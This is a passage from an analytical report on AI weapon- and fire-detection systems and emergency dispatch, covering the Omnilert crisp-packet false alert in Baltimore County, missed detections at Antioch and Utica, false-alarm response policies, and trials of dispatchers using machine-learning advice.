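The accounts also disagree on what caused the false alert. Omnilert blamed problems with the image, including the lighting on the crisp packet. The inspector general said the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which held an unidentified item near his hip. The difference matters for preventing a repeat, because if the hand's position was enough, a phone or a glove could set off another alert just as easily.

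### Why the cancellation failed to stop the police

The alert went to 15 people, five in the school system and ten in the police department, and an automated cancellation followed. But the principal could still open the picture, and when she reported it, the school's police officer passed it to the precinct as a new report. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone there connected his call to the cancelled alert.

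Neither the school principal nor the police officer who passed on the report had seen a gun. Both were relying on an image that three reviewers had already rejected, but their involvement made the report sound well supported by the time officers set out. A dispatcher who asked "Did you see this yourself?" would have learned that the only evidence was a camera alert.

The description may also have become more alarming before it reached the officers. UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, relaying an Ars Technica article, says the principal acknowledged in a message that the object might not be a weapon. If so, that doubt had been lost by the time officers responded to a person "with a weapon". The complaint also alleges that the officers had the picture and did not look at it before drawing their guns.

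A rough calculation suggests there was little reason to send armed police. If one alert in 100 is real, and reviewers cancel 95 percent of false alerts and 5 percent of real ones, the chance that a cancelled alert is real is about one in 1,900. This is far below the break-even probability of 17 to 50 percent for sending armed police in the earlier examples. A witness who had seen a gun would change the odds a great deal, but looking at the same picture again barely changes them.

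The inspector general recommended that the school system reconsider how many people receive alerts, replace text messages with Omnilert's app, and train its executive staff and the police twice a year. According to WMAR-2 News, the investigators also warned that the school system loses control over alerts once police are involved. The school system accepted the recommendations and said it had retrained all administrators and its police partners that November.

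Training should help, but it depends on people remembering the procedure on an unusual evening. Replacing the picture at the link in the original message with a large "cancelled" notice would be more reliable. A shorter distribution list would mean fewer people who could mistakenly treat a cancelled alert as live, but also fewer who could object if the reviewers cancelled a real one.

*Omnilert*, by the students' lawyers at the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, recommends that cancellations appear automatically in the dispatch system, that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending anyone, and that officers know when a report began with an AI alert. The first two changes would probably have stopped the Kenwood response, if the dispatcher could tell which alert the caller meant. The third might have made the officers more cautious about drawing their guns.

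The lawyers also want the designated reviewers to agree before anyone overrides a cancellation. That rule needs an exception for new evidence. A teacher who sees a pistol in a corridor should phone the police at once, whatever the reviewers decided about a camera image.

### A 90 percent score when almost every alert is false

According to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's press release, *Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026), the system's alert to the school gave a 90 percent probability of a gun. But far fewer than 90 percent of alerts in Baltimore County turned out to involve a gun, so the score did not give the real chance of one.

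The school system had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and the inspector general found that fewer than 1 percent of them required a call to the police. The complaint describes the rest as false positives, which is the source of the widely reported figure of "more than 99%", as in WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response*. An alert that didn't require a call to the police isn't necessarily a false positive, since it may have shown a toy gun or an officer's holstered pistol, but for a dispatcher it still counts as a false alarm.

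Engel, who represents the students, says the county has 12 false alarms a day. The basis for his figure is unclear, but it is consistent with the thousands of alerts in the inspector general's account. At that rate, the county would have more than 4,000 false alarms a year. The school system said it had connected over 7,000 cameras, so a typical camera would produce a false alarm only about once every 19 months.

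Most of these false alarms do little damage. If each takes three people two minutes to dismiss, as at Kenwood, 12 a day take up a little over an hour of staff time. The danger comes from the few that get past the reviewers or are still acted on after being cancelled. If that happened to one in 1,000, police would respond to a nonexistent gun in a county school about four times a year. An agency that plans to tolerate thousands of false alarms therefore needs a very dependable way of stopping them before police respond, and should count how often that method fails.

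Police also responded to a false Omnilert alarm at Parkville High School, in the same county as Kenwood. Staff moved students so that crews could search the building, and the crews found no threat, according to CBS News' *AI gun detection system triggers false alarm at Baltimore County high school*. The article does not explain what the camera had detected or whether school safety officials had validated the alert.

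### Training and racial bias

Investigators heard that administrators had trained in person on Omnilert before it went live, but they could not confirm this because nobody produced attendance records. There had been only a few meetings about the system and no individual training. UA.News says the inspector general found that the Kenwood principal had received no training, but the Baltimore Banner's fuller account shows only that the school system couldn't show who had been trained.

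All four students are Black, and complainants alleged to the inspector general that the software targeted students of colour. The inspector general found that the software "did not show any bias", because it detects objects and does not use race or gender. Omnilert now cites this finding in its defence.

The reasoning does not fully support the conclusion. A program that never receives a person's race can still make more mistakes about some groups than others, for example if it handles dark skin badly in poor light. To test for this, investigators would need to compare false alarms for students of different races in similar footage. The press accounts describe no such comparison, and a single incident could not provide one.

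The inspector general's finding about the software also leaves open whether race affected how people acted on the alert. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, asked whether the principal would have contacted the police if the students had been white. Engel told WMAR-2 News that the same failures would "probably not" have happened in that case. Neither has direct evidence that race played a role.

### What Omnilert and the school system say

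In October 2025, Omnilert said the image closely resembled a gun and the system had "operated as designed" because it sent a possible threat to people for review. Myriam Rogers, the superintendent at the time, also said the program "did what it was supposed to do" because humans have to verify what it finds, according to CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*.

A detector can make a mistake without malfunctioning. But Omnilert's staff also approved the image, so the error was partly human, and a system that allows alerts to be cancelled must be judged partly by whether people act on the cancellations. Omnilert has since changed its tone. In November 2026 it apologised, telling WMAR-2 News that the students' experience "should not have happened" and that "a canceled alert must stay canceled".

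The company still defends sending anything that could be a gun for review, because it considers missing a real gun the worst possible outcome. The same software did not detect a gun before a deadly shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025. The company's argument is a fair one for a low threshold when a false alarm takes two minutes of a reviewer's time, but not when it can lead armed officers to confront a teenager.

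The students claim in their suit that police had no lawful grounds to detain or search them and that the defendants were negligent, CBS News reported. They want damages and an order barring the county from using Omnilert or similar systems until it has adequate procedures and training. The school system declined to comment on the suit but said it still uses Omnilert in every school, according to TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026). Its three-year, $2.6 million contract ends in 2027.

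### The clarinet in Florida

At Kenwood, the school's reviewers corrected a mistake that the vendor's staff had missed, but at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, no one caught the error before the school went into lockdown. Jacobs reports in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that software from the Pennsylvania company ZeroEyes flagged a student carrying a clarinet. The company's analysts are supposed to confirm each image before they notify a school or the police. The school declared a "code red", and police responded.

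The principal told parents there had been no threat, and asked them to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon. This suggests that the way the student held the clarinet contributed to the false alarm. If so, the analyst faced the same difficulty as the software, because a clarinet held like a rifle looks like a rifle in a single frame. More footage or a call to the front office might have revealed that the student was walking to a music lesson, though the time spent on the call would matter if the gun were real.

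A lockdown is less dangerous than sending officers to confront a named or pictured student. It protects pupils if there is a gunman, though a false alarm frightens them needlessly. A school can therefore reasonably lock its doors on weaker evidence than a dispatcher would need before telling police that a particular child is armed. If a single "confirmed" alert triggers both actions, the school can't lock down without also sending police to confront the student.

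ZeroEyes, which operates in 43 states, trained its software on images of more than 100 types of firearm but has published little about the software's accuracy or false-positive rate. The Florida school district pays $250,000 for the service and calls it an effective deterrent, but gave no figures on how many alerts had been real. Deterrence is hard to measure because a school with no shootings before or after buying the system looks the same whether or not the system works.

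### Rules for alarms that are nearly always false

Fire and police services faced false alarms long before schools bought gun-detection software. Most smoke detectors and burglar alarms follow fixed rules, and burnt toast or a loose door can set them off. When there are too many alarms to check one at a time, an agency can decide in advance which ones it will respond to without further evidence.

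In October 2024 the London Fire Brigade stopped attending automatic fire alarms in most commercial buildings during the day unless someone also phones to report a fire. It still responds to alarms at night and to alarms from places where people sleep, such as hospitals and care homes. During the day, the brigade relies on people in the building to check for a fire, and accepts the risk that one in an empty storeroom will spread before anyone notices.

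An example with invented numbers shows how to weigh that risk. Suppose a city gets 10,000 automatic alarms a year from shops and offices, and 100 of them are real fires. During the day, people also phone in 80 of those fires. If crews go only when somebody phones, the service avoids 9,900 needless trips and arrives late at 20 fires. That saves 495 trips for each delayed response, so the policy is worthwhile unless a delayed response is at least 495 times as bad as a needless trip.

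At night, with few people around, callers might report only 10 of the 100 fires. The same rule would then delay the response to the other 90 and save only 110 trips for each delayed response. Because people are less likely to phone at night, a service could sensibly apply the rule by day and drop it at night, even if alarms are equally unreliable at both times.

The calculation leaves out what crews do when they are spared a trip. Avoiding a trip on a quiet afternoon saves little more than the fuel and the small risk of a collision on the way, but it could save a life if a house is burning nearby. The calculation also leaves out how building managers respond. They may fix faulty detectors once they know that nobody will come for an unconfirmed alarm, or they may assume that a colleague has already phoned.

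Police forces have gone further with burglar alarms. Since 2000, police in Salt Lake City have generally responded only after someone, often a private guard, confirms signs of a break-in. British forces commonly accept confirmation from a second detector, and can stop responding to a building's alarms after repeated false ones. Panic buttons usually fall under different rules because a person presses them deliberately.

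Waiting for a guard to confirm an alarm gives a burglar more time to leave, sends a less protected person to meet him, and favours owners who can pay for a quick patrol. Using a second detector is faster, but as with smoke cameras, it helps only if its errors have different causes from the first detector's. Two motion sensors can both react to the same dog. A sensor on the door and another in the hallway are better, since a person breaking in should trigger them in order.

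Many American cities also charge owners for repeated false alarms, which puts part of the cost on the person who can repair the detector. New York's gunshot detection contract, by contrast, penalised the company for missed shootings but not for false alerts.

Phones that detect car crashes are harder to deal with. Apple added this feature to the iPhone in 2022, using motion algorithms developed from recorded driving and crashes. If the phone detects what seems to be a severe crash, it sounds an alarm and starts a countdown, then calls the emergency services unless the user cancels. During the first winter, call centres near Colorado ski resorts received many automatic calls from the phones of skiers who had fallen harmlessly or stopped sharply. The skiers often didn't notice the countdown because their phones were buried in thick jackets. Apple later adjusted the software.

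A dispatcher can call the phone back, and an answer usually settles whether the alert was false. Silence is much less informative, because an unconscious driver won't answer and neither will a skier who can't hear the phone. Ignoring unanswered crash calls would save the most trips, but it would abandon the people the feature exists to help. The phone's location is more useful. If a silent call comes from a mountain road, the dispatcher could send an ambulance. If it comes from a ski run, the dispatcher could send the ski patrol, which can check easily, though someone badly hurt there would wait longer for an ambulance.

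These rules are hard to apply to gun-detection cameras, because an office worker can check a corridor for smoke but nobody should ask a teacher to approach a possible gunman. The closest equivalent is to lock doors in response to the unconfirmed alert, but require a live camera view or a direct witness before telling officers that someone has a gun.

### Do false warnings make people stop responding?

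The harms so far fall on crews and the people they confront. Repeated false alarms could also cause harm later if people learn to ignore warnings and stay put when one is real. Official tornado warnings in the United States offer a good test of this, because most are false alarms and the false alarm rate varies from place to place.

In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of past warnings had been false, after allowing for features of the tornadoes and the places they struck. Because the study measured casualties, the outcome that matters most, it is stronger evidence than asking people what they would do. But it didn't observe anybody ignoring a warning, and places with many false alarms may differ in ways it didn't account for, such as how many residents have a safe room.

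Researchers have tried to fill that gap with surveys, but the results conflict. Joseph Ripberger and colleagues found that people in areas with more false alarms and missed tornadoes tended to notice, and that those who thought the warnings were inaccurate trusted the weather service less and were less inclined to respond. Joseph Trainor and colleagues also found that people in counties with higher false-alarm rates were less likely to report taking protective action. Yet in their survey, people's impressions of the local rate did not match the actual rate. If residents don't know that their county has many false alarms, it is harder to explain how the rate would change their behaviour, unless past false alarms affect them without their keeping count.

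JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues (2019) surveyed residents of the south-eastern states and found no link between a county's actual false-alarm rate and whether people took protective action. People who believed false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to say they sheltered. This may be because people who take warnings seriously pay more attention to whether the warnings prove correct.

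The studies measure different things, which may explain why they disagree. Survey answers depend on memory and on what people like to think they would do. "False alarm" is also ambiguous. The weather service counts a warning as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area, but a resident who saw a tornado in the next county may think the warning was right. The evidence makes it plausible that people respond somewhat less to warnings after false alarms, but it doesn't show that the effect is large everywhere or that people stop listening after a set number of mistakes.

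Even if false alarms do make people less likely to respond, that would not by itself justify issuing fewer warnings. Suppose a system warns of 80 percent of tornadoes and half the public takes cover when warned, so warnings protect 40 percent of the people in danger. If raising the warning threshold cut false alarms but lowered the detection rate to 60 percent, the share who take cover would have to rise from 50 to 67 percent to protect as many people. None of these studies tests whether cutting false alarms would increase the response that much.

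Tornado studies are also a poor guide to schools, where pupils do what staff tell them, and to police and fire crews, whose job requires them to go. Crews may still set out more slowly after many wasted trips, or expect to find nothing when they arrive. Experience may not make armed officers gentler, though the complaint about Kenwood is only one small piece of evidence for this. It quotes an officer swearing about "Omnilerts", in the plural, after the search, which suggests that he had dealt with them before, yet the officers had arrived with their guns drawn.

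## Missed detections: how they are found and covered

Omnilert's software failed to detect a gun at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, on 22 January 2025, nine months before it mistook a crisp packet for one at Kenwood. The system was running but raised no alert for the pistol that a 17-year-old student fired in the cafeteria. He fired ten shots in 17 seconds, according to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*. He killed a 16-year-old, Josselin Corea Escalante, and wounded at least one other student before shooting himself.

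### Why the cameras missed the gun

The school district and Omnilert explain the miss differently. The district's spokesman said the student "wasn't close enough to get an accurate read", according to a court complaint described in NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company*. Omnilert told WPLN News that the gun was never in view. The district had put the software on about a quarter of the school's cameras. Only one of those was in the cafeteria, and the company says it pointed at a different part of the room. Omnilert believes the student kept the pistol hidden until he started shooting.

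If the gun was outside the picture, no software could have found it, and the district needed more cameras or a better angle. If it was in the picture but too small to recognise, a closer camera or a lower threshold might have worked. The footage should show which explanation is right. Omnilert points out that the same camera later flagged police officers' guns. This is good evidence that the system was working, but it doesn't show that the camera could have detected a pistol where the student stood.

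Even a clear view of the pistol might not have helped. Omnilert's chief executive told CNN that the system usually starts an emergency response within 20 seconds of detecting a weapon (Musa, *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school*). If the student drew the pistol only when he began to fire, the response could have started after his last shot.

Critics argue that the school should have used other safeguards. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union told CNN that attackers usually hide their guns until shortly before using them, which leaves a camera little time. A metal detector can find a hidden gun at the door, but Antioch had none. Fran Bush, a former school board member, is among those who say a detector would probably have found the pistol.

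Others would have intervened earlier. The student had recently served a suspension for threatening somebody with a box cutter. Futurism's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble* quotes David Riedman, who maintains a database of school shootings, as saying that he had never seen one where there was "a lack of notification", and that the money for the software could have paid for a counsellor.

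Cameras are a poor defence against a hidden pistol, as the critics say. But some attackers carry their guns openly, so Marlow goes too far when he gives the software "zero chance" of preventing a school shooting. The district's spokesman said it would have helped at the Covenant School in Nashville, where an intruder killed six people in March 2023. That is plausible but untested, and researchers have little or no evidence that gun-detection cameras have prevented a school shooting. Metal detectors also have gaps, since an attacker can shoot through a locked door. After the Antioch shooting, the district put Omnilert on more cameras and bought walk-through scanners from another company, Evolv.

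### Five causes and their remedies

| Cause of the miss | Example | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside the sensor's view | A pistol under a jacket, a fire in a canyon | Move or add sensors, or cover the gap with a different safeguard |
| Below the threshold | Smoke too faint to get a high score | Lower the threshold or improve the software, and plan for more false alarms |
| Wrongly rejected by a reviewer | A real gun taken for an umbrella | Have a second person recheck discarded alerts |
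| System down | A power cut or a broken data link | Backup power, regular tests and a substitute watch |
| Alert not delivered | A message to a phone that is switched off | Require an acknowledgement, and alert somebody else if none comes |

An agency can add sensors where a camera points the wrong way or lower a threshold that is set too high, but neither fix solves the other problem. To tell the causes apart, the agency needs the original recording, the score the software gave it, the reviewer's decision and the delivery record. A contract should require the vendor to keep all four, including for events that never reached the agency.

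Evolv's scanners, which combine sensors with machine learning, can miss weapons when the detection threshold is too high and react to harmless objects when it is too low. In October 2022, a student in Utica, New York, carried a hunting knife through one in his backpack and stabbed a classmate. A school board member told WOUR that the scanner had not been calibrated to detect knives. Blad (2023), in *Schools Turn to AI to Detect Weapons*, reports that the district replaced the high school's scanners with metal detectors and set those in its other schools to their highest sensitivity. Those scanners now also react to harmless objects, and a search over a metal lunch box left one young girl in tears. The weak Android warnings in Turkey were also threshold misses, because the software detected the earthquake but underestimated it.

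Rechecking discarded alerts can take little time. In the invented city with cameras in its bus stations, reviewers discarded 360 alerts in a year, one of which showed a real gunman. A second person spending a minute on each could recheck them all in six hours. Checking a random tenth would save most of that time but have a 90 percent chance of missing the alert that showed the gunman.

Outages matter more than you would expect from a vendor's uptime figure, because high winds can cut the power and spread fires on the same day. A camera network that works 99 percent of the time is down for nearly four days a year. If fires are five times as common during outages as at other times, about 5 percent of fires will start while the cameras are down.

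A status light can also stay green while a camera shows a frozen picture or points at a wall. A better test is to carry a training pistol past every camera when the school is empty and check that the alert reaches the person who should act on it. Doing this in the Antioch cafeteria could have revealed which parts of the room the software did not cover.

### Why misses stay invisible

A detection system logs only its alerts, so an event it misses leaves no entry. Evolv told Blad that its customers had used its scanners to tag more than 176,000 weapons in 2022. With that total, the miss rate could have been 1 percent or 50 percent, because nobody counted the weapons that got through. Utica learned of one miss from the stabbing and of another when a staff member reported that a police officer had walked through a scanner with his service weapon.

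A fall in detections is just as hard to interpret. By the spring before they installed Evolv scanners, Atlanta's schools had confiscated 30 guns from students, compared with seven by the same point a year later. Their safety director took this as a sign that the problem had shrunk. He may be right, but he also said that some students had avoided the scanners by passing guns through windows and side doors, which would also lower the count.

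An agency can find missed detections by continuing to compare the system's alerts with outside records, as it did during silent running. For a fire camera, those records are emergency calls and the fire service's incident reports. For gunshot sensors, hospital records of gunshot wounds can reveal shootings that nobody phoned in, although they leave out shots that hit no one. New York knew about the gunfire that its sensors missed in Manhattan only because there was evidence of it outside the system.

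The agency has to decide beforehand what counts as a match, such as an alert within two kilometres of the reported fire and no more than 30 minutes after the first call. A looser rule will hide misses by counting alerts for other events as detections. Hospitals can protect patients by sharing only the time and approximate place of each shooting.

### Estimating the fires that nobody recorded

Comparing two lists of fires shows which fires appear on only one. It can also give an estimate of how many are on neither, through capture–recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake.

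Suppose that in one season cameras find 60 fires, callers report 80, and 48 fires are on both lists. The cameras found 48 of the 80 fires that callers reported, so their estimated sensitivity is 48/80, or 60 percent. If they also found 60 percent of all fires, the 60 they found imply a total of 100:

estimated total = (found by cameras × reported by callers) / on both lists = 60 × 80 / 48 = 100

The two lists together contain 60 + 80 − 48 = 92 different fires, so about eight fires were found by neither cameras nor callers.

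This works only if the cameras are equally likely to find a fire whether or not somebody phones about it. In practice, a tall column of smoke near a road attracts both cameras and callers, while both may miss a small fire in a remote valley. The following invented season produces exactly the same 60, 80 and 48:

| | Conspicuous fires | Faint fires | All fires |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actual number | 64 | 80 | 144 |
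| Found by cameras | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Reported by callers | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| On both lists | 45 | 3 | 48 |
| On neither list | 1 | 51 | 52 |

The estimate would still be 100 fires, but there were really 144. The cameras' true sensitivity was 60/144, or 42 percent, rather than the estimated 60 percent. There were 52 unrecorded fires, not the estimated eight, and nearly all of them were faint.

Calculating each group separately fixes the problem here. The estimate is 48 × 60 / 45 = 64 for conspicuous fires and 12 × 20 / 3 = 80 for faint ones. A real agency could group fires by size, distance from a road and time of day, but the groups soon become too small. Only three faint fires are on both lists, so one more would lower that group's estimate to 60, and one fewer would raise it to 120.

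The method can also overestimate the total, which makes the cameras look worse than they are. This happens when the cameras cover mainly empty hills and callers report mainly fires near towns, because few fires are then on both lists. Poor record-keeping has the same effect. If clerks fail to match the two records for eight of the 48 shared fires, the estimate rises to 60 × 80 / 40 = 120. False alarms left on the cameras' list also inflate the estimate.

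California has published only part of the data such an estimate needs. The 2024 totals, also given in Rogers's *Over 1,000 AI cameras help spot Calif. wildfires*, include 1,668 camera detections. Of these, 1,032 did not come before a 911 call, so those fires presumably belong on both lists. Some of the other 636 do too if someone called later, but the totals don't show how many. The state would also have to publish the number of fires that callers reported.

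### When cameras replace people

A system that misses 40 percent of fires can still be useful alongside other ways of finding them, but it can leave an area less safe if the agency replaces a better safeguard with it.

Saskatchewan, in Canada, replaced the observers in its fire towers with cameras. The province said cameras were safer, cheaper and more effective, while the observers' union said the change endangered the public, according to Global News' *Union asks province to hold off on fire tower cameras*. About 38 seasonal workers were due to lose their jobs. The union's president later told MBC Radio that the province was dismantling towers before it had installed the cameras, leaving large areas unwatched. He also said the province had to increase helicopter patrols, at over $2,000 an hour. An official replied that the patrols fell under an existing contract.

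People still watch the pictures from Saskatchewan's wildfire detection towers. Software flags anything that might be smoke, and staff confirm or reject it, according to the Prince Albert Daily Herald's *Saskatchewan has 42 wildfire detection towers, but no AI camera system* (2026). The official in charge said this was not AI, but his description doesn't make clear whether the software follows fixed rules or uses machine learning.

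Both sides had an interest in the dispute, the union in protecting jobs and the province in defending its decision. None of these reports compares how quickly observers and cameras found fires. They document that cameras displaced people, but not that more fires went unnoticed as a result. Running both systems for a season would have prevented the gap the union described and given the province two lists of fires to compare.

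The Las Vegas Sun reported that an agency in south-west Oregon made a similar change, replacing eight staffed lookouts with cameras and six people to monitor them. Zeyn O'Leary, an Oregon lookout, told KNAU (2025) that people usually spot fires sooner than cameras and at much greater distances. He has an interest in the answer, but a two-source comparison could test his claim. Lookouts also do work that a detection rate doesn't measure. In an Arizona Republic article also carried by the Arizona Daily Star, a volunteer in California recalled redirecting a truckload of firefighters who had taken the wrong road.

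In Arizona's Coconino National Forest, the US Forest Service and an electricity company put 16 cameras on lookout towers but had no immediate plans to replace the people who work as lookouts. The school at Antioch had no metal detectors. The reports don't show that the software displaced them, and the district may have had other reasons for not using them.

### Covering the gaps

The simplest backup is to let people keep reporting emergencies themselves. Schools in Charlotte, North Carolina, that used Evolv scanners found four guns on students in the first part of a school year. Some were discovered through word of mouth, after students had brought them in through another entrance. In Georgia, Apalachee High School installed panic buttons less than a week before a shooting there in September 2024, and the buttons notified the police almost instantly. A panic button works wherever the gun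 is, as long as somebody can reach the button.

Dispatchers should never treat the absence of an alert as proof of safety. Suppose that half of the calls about smoke in an area turn out to be real fires, and that the cameras detect 60 percent of fires there. If a call comes in and the cameras have raised no alert, the chance of a fire falls from 50 to about 29 percent. That is still about six times the 4.8 percent chance that was enough to justify sending an engine in the earlier example. If the place is out of the cameras' view, or the cameras aren't working, the lack of an alert should not lower the estimate.

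During an outage, the agency should therefore tell the dispatcher which area has lost coverage and until when, and arrange a substitute such as a patrol or a staffed tower. Human fire lookouts have gaps in coverage too. Russell and Rusnell report in *Canada* that, according to Alberta's largest union, a compulsory day off left up to ten lookout towers empty at a time, and several fires went undetected for up to a day. When a school's gun detection is down, the school should tell its staff and the police privately, because a public announcement could help an attacker.

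Evolv makes a similar argument for keeping its scanners' weaknesses out of its marketing, but says it explains them to customers. In Utica, though, a previous superintendent wrongly told the school board that the scanners would detect all weapons, including knives. Staff who believe that have no reason to keep looking for knives.

Each miss needs a review even if nobody was hurt. Utica's own investigation found that the scanners had missed knives three times before the stabbing. If the district had treated the first miss as seriously as a stabbing, it could have changed the settings or brought in metal detectors sooner. Reviewers should find the cause from the recordings, assign someone to fix it by a set date, and repeat the event as a test. In Utica, that would have meant sending a similar knife through the scanner in a backpack.

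## How dispatchers respond to a machine's advice

A dispatcher can misuse a machine's advice in three ways. She can follow a wrong alert and send armed officers to a man carrying only an umbrella. She can overlook an emergency because the software did not flag it. Or, after many false alerts, she can ignore one that is correct.

Automation bias is the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own search for information. Its forms include commission errors, in which a dispatcher follows a wrong alert, and omission errors, in which a dispatcher overlooks something the software missed. Research on this bias began mainly in aviation and health care, according to *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software. Alert fatigue is the habit of ignoring alerts, including correct ones, after too many false ones.

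Pressure can make all of these errors more likely. *Impact of a Prototype Combining Recommender Functionality With Structured Documentation* describes how staff in medical call centres decide quickly on limited information while using decision-support software, looking up records and documenting the call. Human attention is finite, so overload and fatigue can lead to both commission and omission errors, according to *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis*. A tired dispatcher will probably do whatever takes the least effort, which could mean accepting an alert or dismissing it.

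Accountability could make a dispatcher more or less likely to follow alerts. If managers investigate every missed cardiac arrest but never a needless ambulance trip, she protects herself by following every alert. If they mostly complain about wasted trips, ignoring doubtful alerts is safer for her.

Few experiments have involved real dispatchers. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) found 18 studies published between January 2021 and August 2026. Only two were randomised trials, one in Denmark and one in Sweden.

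### The Copenhagen trial

The Danish trial ran in Copenhagen from September 2018 to December 2019, so it tested an older system. It used machine-learning software from Corti, whose software Seattle has also used. The software analysed emergency calls and updated its estimate of the chance of a cardiac arrest every second. Blomberg and colleagues found that this model identified more arrests than the dispatchers did, but more than four in five of its alerts were wrong.

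When the estimate passed a threshold, a computer assigned the call at random to one of two groups. In one group, a conspicuous alert appeared on the dispatcher's main screen. In the other, the system recorded the alert but did not show it. The dispatchers were nurses and paramedics, and they could ignore any alert.

The researchers randomised 5,242 calls. They then excluded 4,588, mostly because the patient had not had a cardiac arrest, which left 654 confirmed arrests:

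| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Recognised by the dispatcher | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Caller received CPR instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

The difference in recognition was not statistically significant. A rough 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of about 2 percentage points to a gain of about 7, so the alerts may have helped a little.

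The trial also had little chance of finding the effect its designers were looking for. They chose a sample size that could detect a gain of 10 percentage points, based on the difference between software and dispatchers in their earlier study. But the trial included only calls that the software had flagged, and dispatchers recognised 90.5 percent of the arrests in those calls without seeing an alert. Even if dispatchers had obeyed every alert, the gain could not have exceeded 9.5 points.

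The timing is stronger evidence that the alerts changed little. Dispatchers recognised an arrest about 20 seconds after an alert appeared, and about 22 seconds after an alert that was hidden from them. If they had been acting on the alerts, the difference should have been much larger. However, the same dispatchers handled calls in both groups, so they may have learned from the alerts they saw and done better on calls where the alert was hidden.

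An alert can help only if the dispatcher would otherwise miss the emergency and the alert changes her mind. In Copenhagen, the alerts seem to have led dispatchers to recognize about a quarter of the flagged cardiac arrests they would otherwise have missed (2.6 of 9.5 percentage points), though the true share could be zero. An agency could not have predicted that share from the software's sensitivity, so it has to measure how dispatchers respond to the alerts.

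### Why a sensible dispatcher might ignore the alerts

In *To explain or not to explain?*, Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022), two of whom were researchers on the trial, discuss why Copenhagen's dispatchers rarely acted on the alerts. They suggest that the dispatchers did not trust software that raised many false alerts and showed neither its confidence nor which part of the conversation had triggered an alert. This explanation came from workshops and has not been tested experimentally.

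The dispatchers' distrust seems reasonable given the trial's results. Following every alert would have meant about 28 needless full responses for each extra arrest recognised, so the software was right only about 3 percent of the time when it disagreed with the dispatcher. Its overall precision is much higher because it includes arrests that the dispatcher recognised anyway.

A dispatcher who overruled the software was nearly always right, and she may never have heard about the cases where she was wrong. She would have learned from experience to ignore the alerts, even though a few could have saved a life.

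The number of alerts is a less likely explanation, because the system showed about five a day across the whole centre, far fewer than the constant alarms in an intensive care unit.

Even a 3 percent chance of cardiac arrest justifies asking the caller another question. Amann and colleagues say the protocol required dispatchers to ask again whether the patient was conscious and breathing, after which they could disregard the alert. Asking takes a few seconds and doesn't commit an ambulance. But it works poorly if the caller keeps mistaking a dying patient's gasps for normal breathing.

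### A later trial in Sweden

Several later studies have measured software on its own. Lee and colleagues describe one by Byrsell and colleagues in which software recognised cardiac arrests after a median of 72 seconds, compared with 94 seconds for dispatchers. *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls* (Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues, 2026) retrospectively evaluated a model for detecting strokes in Norway. These studies can show that software might help, but not that dispatchers would use it well.

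The Swedish randomised trial gave a more encouraging result. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, studied cases where two or more low-priority patients were waiting and one ambulance became free. Dispatchers at two centres selected the waiting patients on screen. In a random half of cases, a machine-learning model then marked the patient it rated most at risk. The dispatcher consulted the nurses who had taken the calls and made the final choice.

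The researchers counted a choice as correct if the ambulance went to the patient who later had the highest National Early Warning Score, a measure of illness based on vital signs such as pulse and breathing. Across 1,245 situations, dispatchers chose correctly 68.3 percent of the time with the model's advice and 62.5 percent without it. Choosing at random would have been correct 55.7 percent of the time.

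The Swedish dispatchers chose the patient the model recommended in 80.9 percent of cases when they could see the recommendation, and in 54.0 percent when they could not. If they had always followed it, they would have been right 72.2 percent of the time. This fits the general finding in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* that a person using a machine usually performs somewhere between the person alone and the machine alone.

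On these figures, the dispatchers overruled the model about 126 times and made roughly 26 fewer correct choices than if they had always followed it. Some of the overrides may still have been sound. The score does not measure pain, for example, and a dispatcher might reasonably send the ambulance to somebody who is in agony but has normal vital signs.

The gain in Sweden is uncertain. The researchers stopped the trial before reaching their planned sample, partly to include it in a doctoral thesis. They warn that small changes in how they filled in missing data could make the result non-significant. Some dispatchers also seem to have repeated the comparison when the computer withheld the advice. Lee and colleagues rate the trial at high risk of bias.

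Dispatchers used the advice in Sweden but hardly at all in Copenhagen, perhaps because the two tasks differed. Swedish dispatchers asked for advice on a choice they had to make anyway, and following it required no extra ambulance. In Copenhagen, the alert interrupted a call and often contradicted what the caller had just said.

Swedish dispatchers took a median of 96 seconds from starting the comparison to sending an ambulance when they had the advice, and 202 seconds when they didn't. The faster dispatch helps the first patient, but dispatchers may also have spent less time questioning the recommendation.

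### Following advice that is wrong

Neither trial shows how often wrong advice misled a dispatcher. The Copenhagen researchers left false alerts out of their comparison, and the Swedish researchers did not report separately how often dispatchers followed correct and wrong recommendations. Most of the evidence on commission errors comes from other jobs.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.

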